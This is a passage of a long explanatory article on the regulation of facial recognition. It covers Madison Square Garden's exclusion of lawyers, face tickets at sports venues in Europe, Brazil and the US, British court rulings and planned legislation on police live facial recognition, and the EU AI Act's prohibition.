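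Critics object that the club has to scan 20,000 people to find perhaps two or three. A club may also be able to ban someone without going to court, so a fan could end up on the watchlist because of a steward's mistake. Once the cameras work, the club can add more names at almost no extra cost.

Venue owners who exclude people they dislike rely on property rights. In the United States, they can generally turn away anyone unless that breaks a specific law, such as one against racial discrimination. A spokesperson for Madison Square Garden said that people have always recognised each other's faces and "we just do it electronically", according to ABC7 New York's *Rally held outside Madison Square Garden over use of face recognition technology* (2026). But a doorman could not recognise every lawyer at dozens of firms, so an owner could hardly enforce a ban on them without facial recognition software.

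### The lawyers and the Girl Scout chaperone

Madison Square Garden (MSG), the Manhattan arena where the New York Knicks play basketball, has used facial recognition at its entrances since 2018. James Dolan controls the arena and other venues, including Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre.

In 2022 the company began barring lawyers who were suing it, along with their colleagues, and claimed the right to stop any of them buying tickets, even for someone else. According to the New York State Bar Association, the company said that opposing lawyers might otherwise talk to its employees improperly. That could be a reason to keep a lawyer away from the staff involved in her case, but it is a poor reason to bar her colleagues from concerts.

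In November 2022 Kelly Conlon took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City. Her law firm was involved in a case against the company that runs the venue, though she did not work on it. Guards addressed her by name, named her firm and showed her that she was on an "attorney exclusion list". Although she had a ticket, she had to wait outside in the rain while the girls and the other chaperones watched the show, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Working Group on Facial Recognition Technology and Access to Legal Representation* (2023).

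Guards also removed Alexis Majano from a Knicks game because his firm represented a man injured at a Billy Joel concert. Nicolette Landi missed a Mariah Carey concert that her boyfriend had bought her a ticket to as a birthday present. Within weeks of her firm filing an injury case, every lawyer there had received a letter banning them from all the company's venues, according to the Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden’s use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers*.

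The software recognised the right people in all of these cases, so better accuracy would have made the policy more effective. The policy could also make it harder for injured people to find a lawyer, even if they never go near the arena, because some firms may decline a case if taking it would bar all their lawyers from concerts and Knicks games.

Dolan defended the ban in January 2023, according to Fortune's *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision* (2023). Lawyers may not be the only people affected. Cox (2026) reports in *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* that the venue may also have used the system to turn away a man who had once made a shirt criticising Dolan.

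### What the courts and the state did

Several law firms sued. A judge awarded one lawyer, Myron Rabij, $662 (a $500 fine plus the price of the tickets) after the company stopped him, his wife and their friends from seeing a Ukrainian rock band. The judge found that the company had "knowingly violated" the law by turning him away, but dismissed his privacy claim about facial recognition, according to the Law Gazette. A $500 fine may well not deter an arena that wants to discourage lawsuits.

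Another case relied on New York City's biometric law, which requires businesses that collect biometric data to put up a sign and bars them from selling or otherwise profiting from the data. The plaintiffs argued that MSG profited from the scans because the scans deterred lawsuits. A federal court dismissed the case, according to Biometric Update's *MSGE wins dismissal of biometric data privacy law allegations*. Under that law, an arena can apparently scan every visitor to find people in conflict with its owner, as long as it puts up a sign and doesn't trade in the data.

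The State Liquor Authority instead relied on its licensing rules, which require venues licensed to sell alcohol to admit the public. It charged MSG with breaking those rules by barring the lawyers. Dolan called the authority a "gangster-like governmental organization" and held up a flyer on television with its chief's phone number and email address. MSG also sued to stop the proceedings, but a judge threw out the suit in early 2023, according to Gothamist's *James Dolan’s rare TV interview didn’t help Madison Square Garden in court* (2023).

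The authority was then free to pursue its charges, but it dropped them in July 2026 in a settlement. Kost (2026), in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*, reports that the Garden, Radio City and the Beacon Theatre each paid $10,000 over an unauthorised corporate change unrelated to facial recognition. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a good-government group, said the authority had appeared to be in a strong legal position and "essentially capitulated". Rubinstein and Kilgannon (2026), in *Inquiry Into Dolan’s Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap on Wrist*, report that Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan borough president, was disappointed that the authority had not used its powers more aggressively.

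The authority said that dropping the charges did not mean it endorsed the policy, and that it could still act on future complaints. It is reviewing whether its rules should cover how venues decide whom to admit. Its case ended after more than three years without a ruling on whether a licensed venue may exclude people because of where they work.

The liquor charges concerned the exclusion rather than the scan, which was the subject of the privacy claims. Someone who objects mainly to Conlon's exclusion could support a law against this kind of retaliation, which would apply even if guards recognised her from a printed photograph. Such a law would not help a visitor who objects to being scanned.

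### The breach and the activist file

In June 2026 a hacking group called ShinyHunters stole data from MSG and demanded payment. When MSG missed the deadline, the group published 45 gigabytes of files.

Reports differ on what the published files contain. Constantin (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* that they include facial recognition surveillance logs from up to 26 million visitors. Have I Been Pwned's *Madison Square Garden Sports Data Breach*, an entry on a website that tracks stolen data, counts almost ten million email addresses. It also lists names, phone numbers, home addresses and customer service records, but no face images or templates. A sample examined in 404 Media's *Hackers Publish Knicks and Madison Square Garden Data Online* included customers' emails and a list rating celebrities as "Low Risk" or "High Risk".

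A visitor has sued MSG for negligence, alleging that the leak included threat assessments with biometric information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Sued After ShinyHunters Data Leak News* (2026). A log showing that guards recognised someone on a certain night would be sensitive, but a thief couldn't use it as a template to recognise her elsewhere. The breach clearly exposed a lot of personal data, but it is much less clear whether that data included any templates.

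The stolen files also contained a document called "Facial Recognition Activists", dated 23 December 2022, the week the story of the excluded lawyers became national news. Cox reports that it profiled three critics of MSG's cameras: Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, Adam Schwartz of the EFF, and Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group. It listed their social media accounts, follower numbers, public comments and, where available, contact details. In one saved tweet, posted 16 hours earlier, Greer asked which city councillors might propose a ban like the one in Portland, Oregon.

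Companies often keep track of what their critics say in public, and the document doesn't show that MSG put any of the three on a watchlist. The document is more worrying because MSG was already excluding lawyers for where they worked. The company kept files on its critics and ran cameras at every door, so it could easily have started excluding critics too.

MSG disputes some of the reporting about its surveillance. In July 2026 it sued the magazine Wired over an article about a leaked database with nearly 40,000 entries on prominent people. MSG says it uses the database for customer relations, and Wired stands by its article.

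### New York City's bill

Hanif's bill would bar businesses from using customers' faces, irises, voices, fingerprints or walk to identify or verify them, and from selling their biometric data or sharing it with third parties. It covers any "place or provider of public accommodation", which includes arenas, concert halls, shops and restaurants. Hanif first introduced the bill in 2023, and the current version dates from January 2026.

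Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). In theory, an arena that knowingly scanned 10,000 people at one concert could owe them $50 million. The 2024 version of the bill, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 217*, set damages of $500 for negligent violations and let courts order a business to stop. It did not apply to government agencies, so police could have continued to use the technology.

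It is unclear whether an arena could still offer face tickets to fans who want them. The New York City Council's summary of *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026) describes both a ban on using the technology to verify or identify customers and a duty to get written consent before using it. If the ban is absolute, a consent rule for identification is unnecessary. The 2024 text had a similar structure, but its consent rule covered data collection, and nothing in it let customers waive the ban on use. The Partnership for New York City therefore seems right that the wording would probably prohibit voluntary face tickets.

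The business group wants the Council to exempt voluntary and security uses from the bill. An exemption for voluntary use would preserve most of the convenience of face tickets. A broad security exemption could defeat the bill's purpose, because MSG could describe its exclusion list as a security measure.

Small businesses also say they need the technology to prevent crime, according to ABC7 New York. Supporters of the bill reply that the technology isn't necessary for security, since MSG turned its cameras off for Taylor Swift's wedding. That is weak evidence, because the hosts of a private wedding choose their guests, while an arena admits thousands of strangers. Comparing the number of violent incidents at similar arenas with and without the technology would be a better test.

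Some supporters are mainly worried about the risks to immigrants. *Testimony* (2026) by NYCDSA Tech Action, a group of local democratic socialists, argues that immigration enforcement relies partly on private companies' facial recognition tools and databases. Hanif fears that immigration authorities could get hold of leaked face data, though she accepts that this danger is theoretical so far.

Support for the bill grew during 2026. In March the city's consumer protection department took no position and said it lacked the expertise to regulate biometrics (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). By August its commissioner, Samuel Levine, was speaking for the ban at a rally outside the Garden, and supporters said Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration backed it. At the start of that month 26 of the 51 councillors supported the bill, the most up to then, according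 to Documented's *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (2026). By 14 August it had 28 co-sponsors.

Most Council members had co-sponsored the bill, but to get a vote it still needed the backing of the speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it. On 13 November the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project praised the Council for banning the use of customers' personal data to set individual prices, but still urged it to ban facial recognition in businesses.

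Syracuse, a smaller city in New York State, acted faster than New York City. Its council voted unanimously in May 2026 to ban businesses from using biometric surveillance, according to WRVO's *Syracuse lawmakers vote unanimously to ban use of biometric technology by businesses* (2026). The councillors wanted to act before the technology became common there. Many shops in New York City already use it and would have to stop under a ban.

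### Why European regulators reached different answers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The only exceptions a stadium can realistically rely on are the visitor's explicit consent and a substantial public interest recognised in law. Regulators also ask whether the scan is necessary and proportionate.

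A scan is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the purpose about as well. It is proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion on everyone scanned, including people who have done nothing wrong. Consent is free only if visitors understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing out.

Spain's data-protection authority fined the football club Osasuna €200,000 for using facial recognition to admit supporters to its stadium in Pamplona. Enrolment was voluntary, and supporters could still enter without a face scan. Spanish regulators also intervened against a system at Valencia. Privacy International's *Moving Goalposts* reports that regulators in Spain and France found such systems neither necessary nor proportionate, because digital tickets worked and were less intrusive. The regulators also doubted whether supporters' consent was valid, since supporters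 could feel pressure to take part and knew much less about the system than the club did.

Supporters can freely consent to face scans only if the club offers another entrance, but that entrance shows that the scans aren't necessary for entry. Applied strictly, the reasoning on necessity would rule out almost every face ticket, even for fans who were happy to use one.

A regulator could avoid that result by asking what the face ticket is for. An ordinary ticket is enough to admit fans, but it may not be enough to let willing fans in faster. If faster entry is the purpose, the club would have to show that its face lanes are faster and that opening a few more gates would not achieve the same improvement.

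How the club stores the data also matters. In a 2024 opinion on face scans at airports, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted systems in which passengers keep the template on their own device or hold the only key to it. It rejected central storage where the airport or airline held the key. A football club could use a similar design, which would leave hackers much less to steal.

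FC Metz, a football club in eastern France, wanted to use facial recognition to identify banned supporters. In 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, warned the club that this would be unlawful because no French law specifically allowed it. In 2019 the Danish regulator had let Brøndby IF, a club near Copenhagen, use facial recognition for much the same purpose. Brøndby's cameras compare people arriving at the stadium with its ban list, and the club does not keep the biometric data of those who don't match.

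The main difference was in national law. Danish law lets the regulator authorise a private organisation to process sensitive data when a substantial public interest requires it, and the regulator accepted that keeping violent supporters out of matches met that test. France had no equivalent rule that Metz could use. The French decision therefore leaves open whether scanning for banned fans can ever be proportionate, and clubs in other countries can't rely on the Danish decision as permission.

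Brøndby also has a better case than Osasuna that it needs the cameras, because staff can't tell from an ordinary ticket that a banned man has borrowed it. They could instead check every ticket against an identity card. At ten seconds a person, a crowd of 14,000 would take about 39 hours of staff time, or roughly an hour at 40 gates. This is possible, so whether Brøndby needs the cameras depends partly on how much delay fans should accept to avoid a scan.

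The Danish permission is narrow. Its justification, substantial public interest, would not cover MSG's list of lawyers, because a venue would struggle to argue that keeping out its opponents' lawyers serves that interest.

Few clubs in England's Premier League have adopted facial recognition, according to Privacy International, and police outside the grounds have done most of the scanning around British football. The government's planned code for businesses could therefore set limits before most clubs buy cameras.

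### Brazil makes fans enrol

Spanish regulators punished Osasuna for offering biometric identification, but Brazil's General Sports Law of 2023 requires it at venues that hold more than 20,000 people. These venues must also monitor their turnstiles with cameras. They had until June 2025 to comply. The law does not specify facial recognition, but clubs have mostly chosen it, which is quicker than fingerprinting for a large crowd.

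Biometric entry is meant to keep violent fans out and make everyone else easier to trace. Fans may be less likely to throw flares if they know the club has their names and faces, but much of Brazil's worst football violence happens away from stadiums, where turnstile cameras have no effect. A fall in violence inside stadiums would also be weak evidence that the cameras work, because other measures could explain it, such as São Paulo's rule since 2016 that only home supporters may attend matches between the biggest local clubs. No controlled study seems to have separated the effect of biometric entry from that of such measures.

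Ticket fraud is a better reason to scan faces. The São Paulo club Palmeiras made face entry compulsory in 2023, well before the deadline, partly to fight touts. A tout who buys 50 tickets now needs 50 people willing to register their own faces, and a forged ticket won't open the gate. Touts may find ways around this, such as registering buyers before the match, but they can no longer hand over a ticket outside the ground. Clubs could also reduce touting with named tickets and spot checks, though these would take more staff.

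Biometric entry has also led to arrests of fugitives at matches. Palmeiras agreed to share data with the São Paulo state authorities, who check people entering the stadium against lists of wanted people. Fans who register to watch football are therefore also subject to a police check, which they can't refuse without missing the match. The arrests may be worthwhile, but they don't show that biometric tickets make football safer, because many of those arrested were wanted for reasons unrelated to football.

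In April 2024, police in Aracaju, in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Sergipe, took a 23-year-old fan, João Antônio Trindade Bastos, out of the stands during a state championship final after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a wanted man. They released him after checking his documents. He described the experience publicly, and the state government suspended police use of the technology.

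A mistake at a face-ticket gate is usually less serious. If the gate fails to recognise one fan in 200, 200 people in a crowd of 40,000 will need help from staff. Some may miss the kick-off, but nobody will treat them as criminals. Another problem with compulsory enrolment is that clubs end up holding children's face data. In 2025 Brazil's data-protection authority began examining how 23 clubs handle biometric data, including children's.

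Consent has almost no role in this system. A fan can stay at home, but a lifelong Palmeiras supporter can't just switch to a club with a smaller stadium. Scanning therefore has to be justified by its public benefit, and so far the evidence that it reduces touting is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces violence.

### When another entrance makes consent real

Unlike Brazil, Major League Baseball in the United States makes face tickets voluntary. Fans who don't want to use its "Go-Ahead Entry" system can enter with an ordinary ticket. Privacy International worries that the data could later be used for other purposes, or that authorities could demand it through legal proceedings. Those risks remain even when fans enrol willingly, so a fan deciding whether to enrol needs to know how long the league keeps her data and who else can get it.

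Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private companies to tell people in writing what they are collecting and why, and to get a written release, before scanning their faces or fingerprints. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In a 2019 case about a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for his season pass, the state's supreme court held that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Legislators amended the law in 2024 so that a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes damages only once.

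Venues can easily offer face tickets under the Illinois law, because fans can sign the release when they register. Enforcing a ban list with facial recognition is very hard, because the venue would need a release from everyone who enters, and a banned fan has no reason to sign one. The law therefore works much like a ban on watchlists in private venues, even though it never mentions them.

Offering another entrance makes consent real only if visitors who use it are not much worse off. The price and the seats should be the same, and the wait should be similar. If the face lane takes five minutes and the ordinary queue takes 40, many people will agree to a scan to avoid missing the start. Some difference is unavoidable if face entry is faster. But a venue can also create one by closing ordinary gates, so a regulator should check how many ordinary gates the venue had before it installed the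 cameras.

Venues need some ordinary gates anyway, because the software fails to recognise some people and others arrive without having enrolled. Letting everyone else use those gates should add only a modest cost, at least while most fans still carry a ticket on their phone.

The cameras also must not scan people in the ordinary queue. A camera above a wide entrance may scan everyone in view and then discard the scans of people who have not enrolled, so those who choose the ordinary lane are scanned anyway. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices advise organisations to separate the lanes so that the system captures only people who have agreed, and to offer the alternative without extra cost or restriction.

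Visitors need to know they have a choice before they reach the camera. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action filed in 2026 accuse Disney of scanning faces at the entrances to its California theme parks without adequate notice or written consent. They argue that Disney should ask visitors to opt in rather than leave it to them to avoid the cameras, according to IBIA's *Speed Read*. A parent queuing with two small children may follow the crowd into the nearest lane without reading the sign, so her entering that lane is poor evidence that she agreed to be scanned.

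Fans who agree to use their face as a ticket have not agreed to be checked against a police list or a list of the owner's opponents. A separate entrance for people who don't want to be scanned doesn't work for ban lists, because banned fans would use it. A venue that wants to find them has to scan people who have not agreed, so it needs a law that allows the search and limits who can be on the list.

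## British rules: two court rulings and a planned statute

British police scan crowds without asking for consent, and no Act of Parliament specifically governs when they may do so, so judges have assessed the practice under general human-rights law. South Wales Police lost in 2020 and the Metropolitan Police won in 2026, mainly because the Met's written rules set out much more precisely whom it would look for and where. The government now wants Parliament to pass a specific law.

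### What "in accordance with the law" means

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities to respect it. Any police interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law". It must also be necessary for an aim such as preventing crime, and proportionate to that aim.

To pass the first test, police need a legal power, and the rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee roughly how police will use it. There must also be safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of the Met case quotes the late judge Lord Bingham, who described arbitrary decisions as those based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

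These rules don't all have to be in an Act of Parliament. Judges also consider a force's published policy, so the police can write many of the limits on their own power.

A use of facial recognition can pass one test and fail the other. Scanning every high street in Britain every day might pass the first test if the rules were clear, but fail the second because it was excessive. A search for one murderer might be easy to justify but still fail the first test if no published rule covered it.

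### Why South Wales Police lost

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade, according to the New Law Journal (2020). He took the force to court with Liberty's support. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, finding that the common law, legislation, official codes and the force's own policies were sufficient.

Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020). According to Tomlinson (2020), this was the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The judges accepted three of his five arguments, and Deka Chambers called the result "a narrow victory" in *Judgment in Bridges* (2020).

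The most important of the three was that officers had too much discretion. They had no clear guidance on whom they could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. The force's watchlist categories included people it wanted intelligence about, which could describe almost anyone.

The force had also failed to carry out a proper data-protection impact assessment, which identifies the risks of using personal data and explains how to reduce them. It had assumed its use of LFR complied with Article 8, so it had not addressed the risks created by the missing limits.

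The third failure concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether what they do might lead to discrimination. South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that it was biased. The supplier had kept secret the details of how it trained the software, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse for the force's failure to check.

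Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought a brief scan had a negligible effect on him, and that scanning many other people did not make that effect more serious. This is a plausible way to think about one person's rights, but a poor way to judge a national policy, because small harms to many people can add up to a large one.

The ruling left police free to use LFR under better rules, and by the summer of 2022, South Wales Police were using it in Cardiff again.

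### The Met's rewritten policy

In Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, the barrister Hannah Slarks describes how the Met wrote its rules to fit the Bridges judgment. Panopticon is published by the chambers whose barristers represented the Met. The force was already planning to review its policy when Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo brought their claim. It accepted that parts of the old policy might suggest a more permissive approach than it intended, and asked the court to pause the case while it finished the review.

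The claim concerned only the new policy, which dates from 11 September 2024. Officers had wrongly stopped Thompson in February of that year, when an earlier policy applied, and the judges did not review that policy.

The Met may now use LFR only in one of three "use cases":

- Use Case A covers crime hotspots and places linked to missing people.
- Use Case B covers protective security, including major events and critical national infrastructure.
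- Use Case C covers a particular location where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted or missing person is likely to be.

For crime hotspots, officers can choose people for the watchlist from five categories, which are linked to types of offence or to court orders. A senior officer has to authorise each deployment and can refuse or change it. Each deployment also needs a proportionality assessment that considers its effect on human rights, including whether it might deter people from protesting.

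The Met finds hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one using three years of crime data, according to William Page's analysis of the ruling for Inforrm, a blog on media and information law. A hexagon is a hotspot if its score is in the top 25% for its Command Unit, one of the areas into which the Met divides the city. Officers can also draw on "operational experience".

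The grid gives police a rule that others can check, but it compares each hexagon only with others in the same Command Unit. Suppose the cut-off over three years is 300 crimes in a central Command Unit and 40 in a suburban one. A hexagon with 100 crimes would be a hotspot in the suburb but not in the centre. If crime halved everywhere, the same hexagons would still qualify. Because a quarter of every Command Unit is always a hotspot, police can't use the grid to determine when an area no longer has enough crime to justify the cameras.

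### Why the High Court upheld it

In April 2026 two judges unanimously dismissed the claim. Thompson and Carlo had argued that the policy left officers too free to decide why, where and against whom to use LFR, but not that LFR was unlawful in principle.

They said that some of the policy's rules on location, taken alone, could justify using LFR in more than half of London. The judges replied that a broad power is not necessarily arbitrary, and that the test was whether clear rules controlled how officers used it. The judges read the limits on purpose, people and places as "interlocking", meaning that officers have to satisfy all of them. A busy street in a hotspot is therefore not enough without a suitable watchlist, a senior officer's approval and a proportionality assessment.

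Thompson and Carlo also objected that "operational experience" was too vague. The judges took the phrase to mean the Met's collective knowledge of crime in London, used alongside data and intelligence reports. They called the process "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer, and thought the public would expect police to use such knowledge.

Another argument was that the policy would let police choose places just because they were crowded. The judges pointed out that the number of passers-by is not one of the criteria, and accepted evidence that some quiet places are hotspots and many busy places are not. Crowds may still affect the choice of places indirectly. If the Met counts crimes in each hexagon without adjusting for the number of visitors, a busy shopping street will tend to score higher than a quiet one where each visitor faces the same risk.

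The judges concluded that the policy gave the claimants "an adequate indication of the circumstances in which LFR will be used", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. This is a modest standard, because a Londoner who reads the policy can learn what kinds of places and people the Met may choose, but not whether a camera will be outside her station on a given day.

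The judges also rejected the claim that LFR had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case. They may be right about a single scan, but the Met now uses LFR far more often. This increase is more relevant to whether the scanning as a whole is proportionate, which nobody had asked the judges to decide.

### What the judges left open

The High Court stressed that it was not judging whether LFR is a good way to police London, so its ruling is not evidence that LFR reduces crime. It refused to admit expert reports on how much of the city the policy could cover and how well the technology works.

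The judges checked that the Met's policy tells officers how to assess proportionality. They didn't decide whether the Met needs LFR or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. Nobody asked them to consider whether all the offences in the watchlist categories are serious enough to justify scanning a crowd.

Bridges's defeat on proportionality may have discouraged the claimants from trying that argument again. The argument might do better now, because the European Court of Human Rights said in its 2023 Glukhin judgment that using facial recognition live requires the highest level of justification. British courts have to take that judgment into account, but the case involved Russian police using the technology against a peaceful protester, which is much harder to defend than searching for a rape suspect.

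The question of discrimination also remains open. The claimants raised the concern that police would use LFR more in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but they did not bring a claim under the equality duty. The judges were not persuaded by the evidence they had. Page calls this a missed opportunity. The policy says officers "should consider" whether a deployment is likely to affect protected groups, and he doubts that this is enough to prevent discrimination in the choice of locations. A future claimant with good data on where police send the vans could raise the issue again.

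The claimants also found two watchlists of identical size and argued that the Met had used the same list in different places. The judges accepted that this might have happened, but said it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. Tailoring the list to each deployment is one of the main safeguards, so if the Met uses much the same list everywhere, as Liberty's figures suggest, the watchlist rules restrain officers less than they appear to.

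The judges also left open how far the policy could apply to permanent cameras, dismissing the question as "speculation". Cameras under the policy are generally moveable, according to 25 Bedford Row's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in London*. But the Croydon pilot of fixed cameras had finished before the ruling, and two months after it the Met announced more fixed cameras for the West End. An officer has to justify using a van in one place for a few hours, and would find it much harder to justify a camera that could run every day for years.

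Thompson has said he intends to appeal. By early December 2026, no higher court seemed to have ruled on the case. If he loses in the British courts, he could go to the European Court of Human Rights, where an earlier ruling may help him. Lord Bingham's definition of arbitrariness comes from a 2006 ruling in which Britain's highest court upheld a power to stop and search people without suspicion. Police had kept that power in force across the whole of London through successive authorisations. In 2010 the European court disagreed, finding that the law did not limit the power enough. The Met's LFR policy has more detailed limits than that law did, so Thompson could still lose.

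Even if he wins, the Met might only have to rewrite its policy, as South Wales Police did. The April ruling covers just one force. Other forces' rules have to meet the same standard, and a force with a vaguer policy could lose for the same reasons as South Wales Police.

### The law the government plans

The Home Office consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, but did not treat them as representative of public opinion, EconoTimes reports. It had promised to reply within 12 weeks but took almost nine months, during which LFR spread to more places.

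The Home Office said in its reply on 4 November 2026 that it would give police and other public bodies "specific powers and obligations" to use facial recognition and similar technologies. The planned Police Reform Bill would apply in England and Wales and cover public bodies that use the technology for law enforcement or for some kinds of safeguarding. It would therefore probably cover councils that run live matching for those purposes.

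The bill would also set up a new watchdog. In the consultation, the government proposed to build it from two posts that already exist, the Forensic Science Regulator and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The watchdog would monitor police use and advise ministers on new risks. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

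Police would have to use technology that had been independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. South Wales Police lost Bridges partly because they had not checked for bias, and this requirement would make testing a clear duty. But the test has to match how police use the software, since the National Physical Laboratory found that whether a product is equitable can depend on the length of the watchlist. Otherwise, a force could buy software that had passed the test and then run it at settings where it would fail.

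The government also plans a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime. The business code would fill a larger gap because a shop is not a public authority, so a customer generally can't sue it under the Human Rights Act as Bridges sued the police. Page argued in his consultation response that the new law should cover private users, and the government's plans partly do this. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, wants to know how anyone will enforce the code.

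| | South Wales Police in Bridges | The Met's 2024 policy | The government's November 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be on the list | Too much left to officers | Five categories for crime hotspots | Refers to "wanted people", without categories |
| Where police can scan | No clear limits | Three use cases, with hotspots based partly on crime data | Where officers believe wanted people could be |
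| Checks for bias | Force took no reasonable steps | Officers should consider effects on protected groups | Independent tests of the technology |
| Outside enforcement | Courts and the Information Commissioner | Courts and the Information Commissioner | A new watchdog that can seek injunctions |

The government's announced limit on location is looser than parts of the Met's policy. Use Case C requires specific intelligence that someone is *likely* to be at a location, while the government refers to areas where officers believe wanted people *could* be. If the statute contains only that condition, the code could still set tighter limits.

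### Which offences, and who approves

The consultation asked how serious an offence should be before police can use the technology, and who should authorise its use, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* (2025). These are probably the two most important choices in the new law. The Home Office announcement did not set a minimum level of seriousness or promise that anyone outside the police would approve deployments.

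The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said there would be "parameters and principles" in law. As an example, she said she would not expect police to use LFR to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. This rules out very little, because most parking fines in England are civil debts that police don't pursue. Shoplifting would be a better test of those limits, since theft is the most common reason for an LFR arrest in London.

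Webster has asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the statute itself. Safeguards in an Act are likely to last longer than those in a code, because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act.

### Objections and the government's answers

Liberty wants Parliament to write a short list of permitted purposes into the statute and to require independent approval, modelled on the EU's AI Act. Police would then have to show someone with no stake in the operation that a search fitted the list. The government has so far answered that intelligence-led, proportionate use, supervised by a watchdog, will be enough. But an independent authoriser could prevent a scan that breaks the rules, while a watchdog that acts afterwards can't undo it.

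Parliament could go further and make specified uses of LFR an offence unless police met the legal conditions. An injunction mainly stops a force from repeating a breach, while a criminal offence could also punish the first one, which would give officers a stronger reason to check the rules beforehand. But it might make them too cautious to use LFR in an emergency, particularly if the conditions were vague.

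JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, objected that ministers were already making decisions the consultation was supposed to inform. It asked them to hold back 40 new vans and to let Parliament examine a draft of the law before the formal bill. It also asked them to drop two measures from the separate Crime and Policing Bill, one creating an offence of hiding one's identity at protests and one on police access to driving-licence photographs. Both could greatly increase how much LFR reveals, because the offence makes it harder to avoid recognition and the photographs could let police search for people they have never arrested.

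The government responds that legal requirements already apply and that LFR is catching dangerous offenders, though ministers also say the law needs to be clearer.

*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use but says data-protection law must remain central. The Information Commissioner already audits police forces, and one audit revealed the pause in Essex. If the new watchdog and the commissioner divide the work badly, each could leave a problem to the other. Webster has also asked for clear coordination between regulators to avoid gaps.

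A specific statute could also make LFR harder to challenge in court. Judges can strike down a police policy that breaches human rights, but they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with those rights, and Parliament can leave it in force. A clear Act would also more easily pass the test that South Wales Police failed, so future cases would depend more on whether the scanning was proportionate. If Parliament gives police a broad power in clear words, opponents who asked for a statute may have fewer ways to limit how police use LFR.

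## What the EU prohibits and what it lets member states allow

The EU's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, prohibits police from using LFR in public but lets each member state pass a law allowing three kinds of search. Without such a law, police in a state bound by the prohibition can't use LFR even to look for a kidnapped child.

The prohibition is in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which explains how it interprets the prohibition. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

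### What the prohibition covers

The prohibition in Article 5(1)(h) applies only to remote biometric identification used in real time, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. A system that lacks any one of these features falls outside the prohibition, though other laws may still restrict it.

The prohibition doesn't cover face verification or systems in which people take an active part, because those are not remote. According to the European Commission, taking an active part means stepping consciously in front of a camera set up for that purpose, so putting up a sign is not enough. The signs and yellow masts at London stations would therefore not exempt the cameras there. A police body camera would count as remote if it filmed hundreds of people at a demonstration and could identify them.

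The Act does not specify how long after filming a search counts as retrospective. The guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. The prohibition therefore doesn't apply if police film people arriving at a concert and run the recording through the software afterwards to identify an attacker. The delay protects people whom police might have stopped at the door, but it does less to protect anonymity, since a search that evening can reveal just as much about who was there.

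A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an indefinite number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. This includes streets, shops, stations, stadiums and the common areas of airports, but not prisons or border checkpoints such as airport passport control.

Law enforcement includes preventing and investigating crime, carrying out sentences and protecting public security. The prohibition covers a private company if it acts on behalf of the police, who must instruct it on all major aspects of the work and supervise it. It doesn't apply if the company looks for criminals on its own behalf. The text of the Act, reproduced in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, leaves the GDPR's limits on biometric data in place for purposes other than law enforcement.

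The prohibition also covers only the use of LFR. Police can install LFR-capable cameras at a city's main station without asking a judge, and need approval only to run a live search. This does little to reassure people who fear that a future government could misuse an existing network.

### The three exceptions

A member state can allow police to use LFR where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

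- To find victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people.
- To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable.
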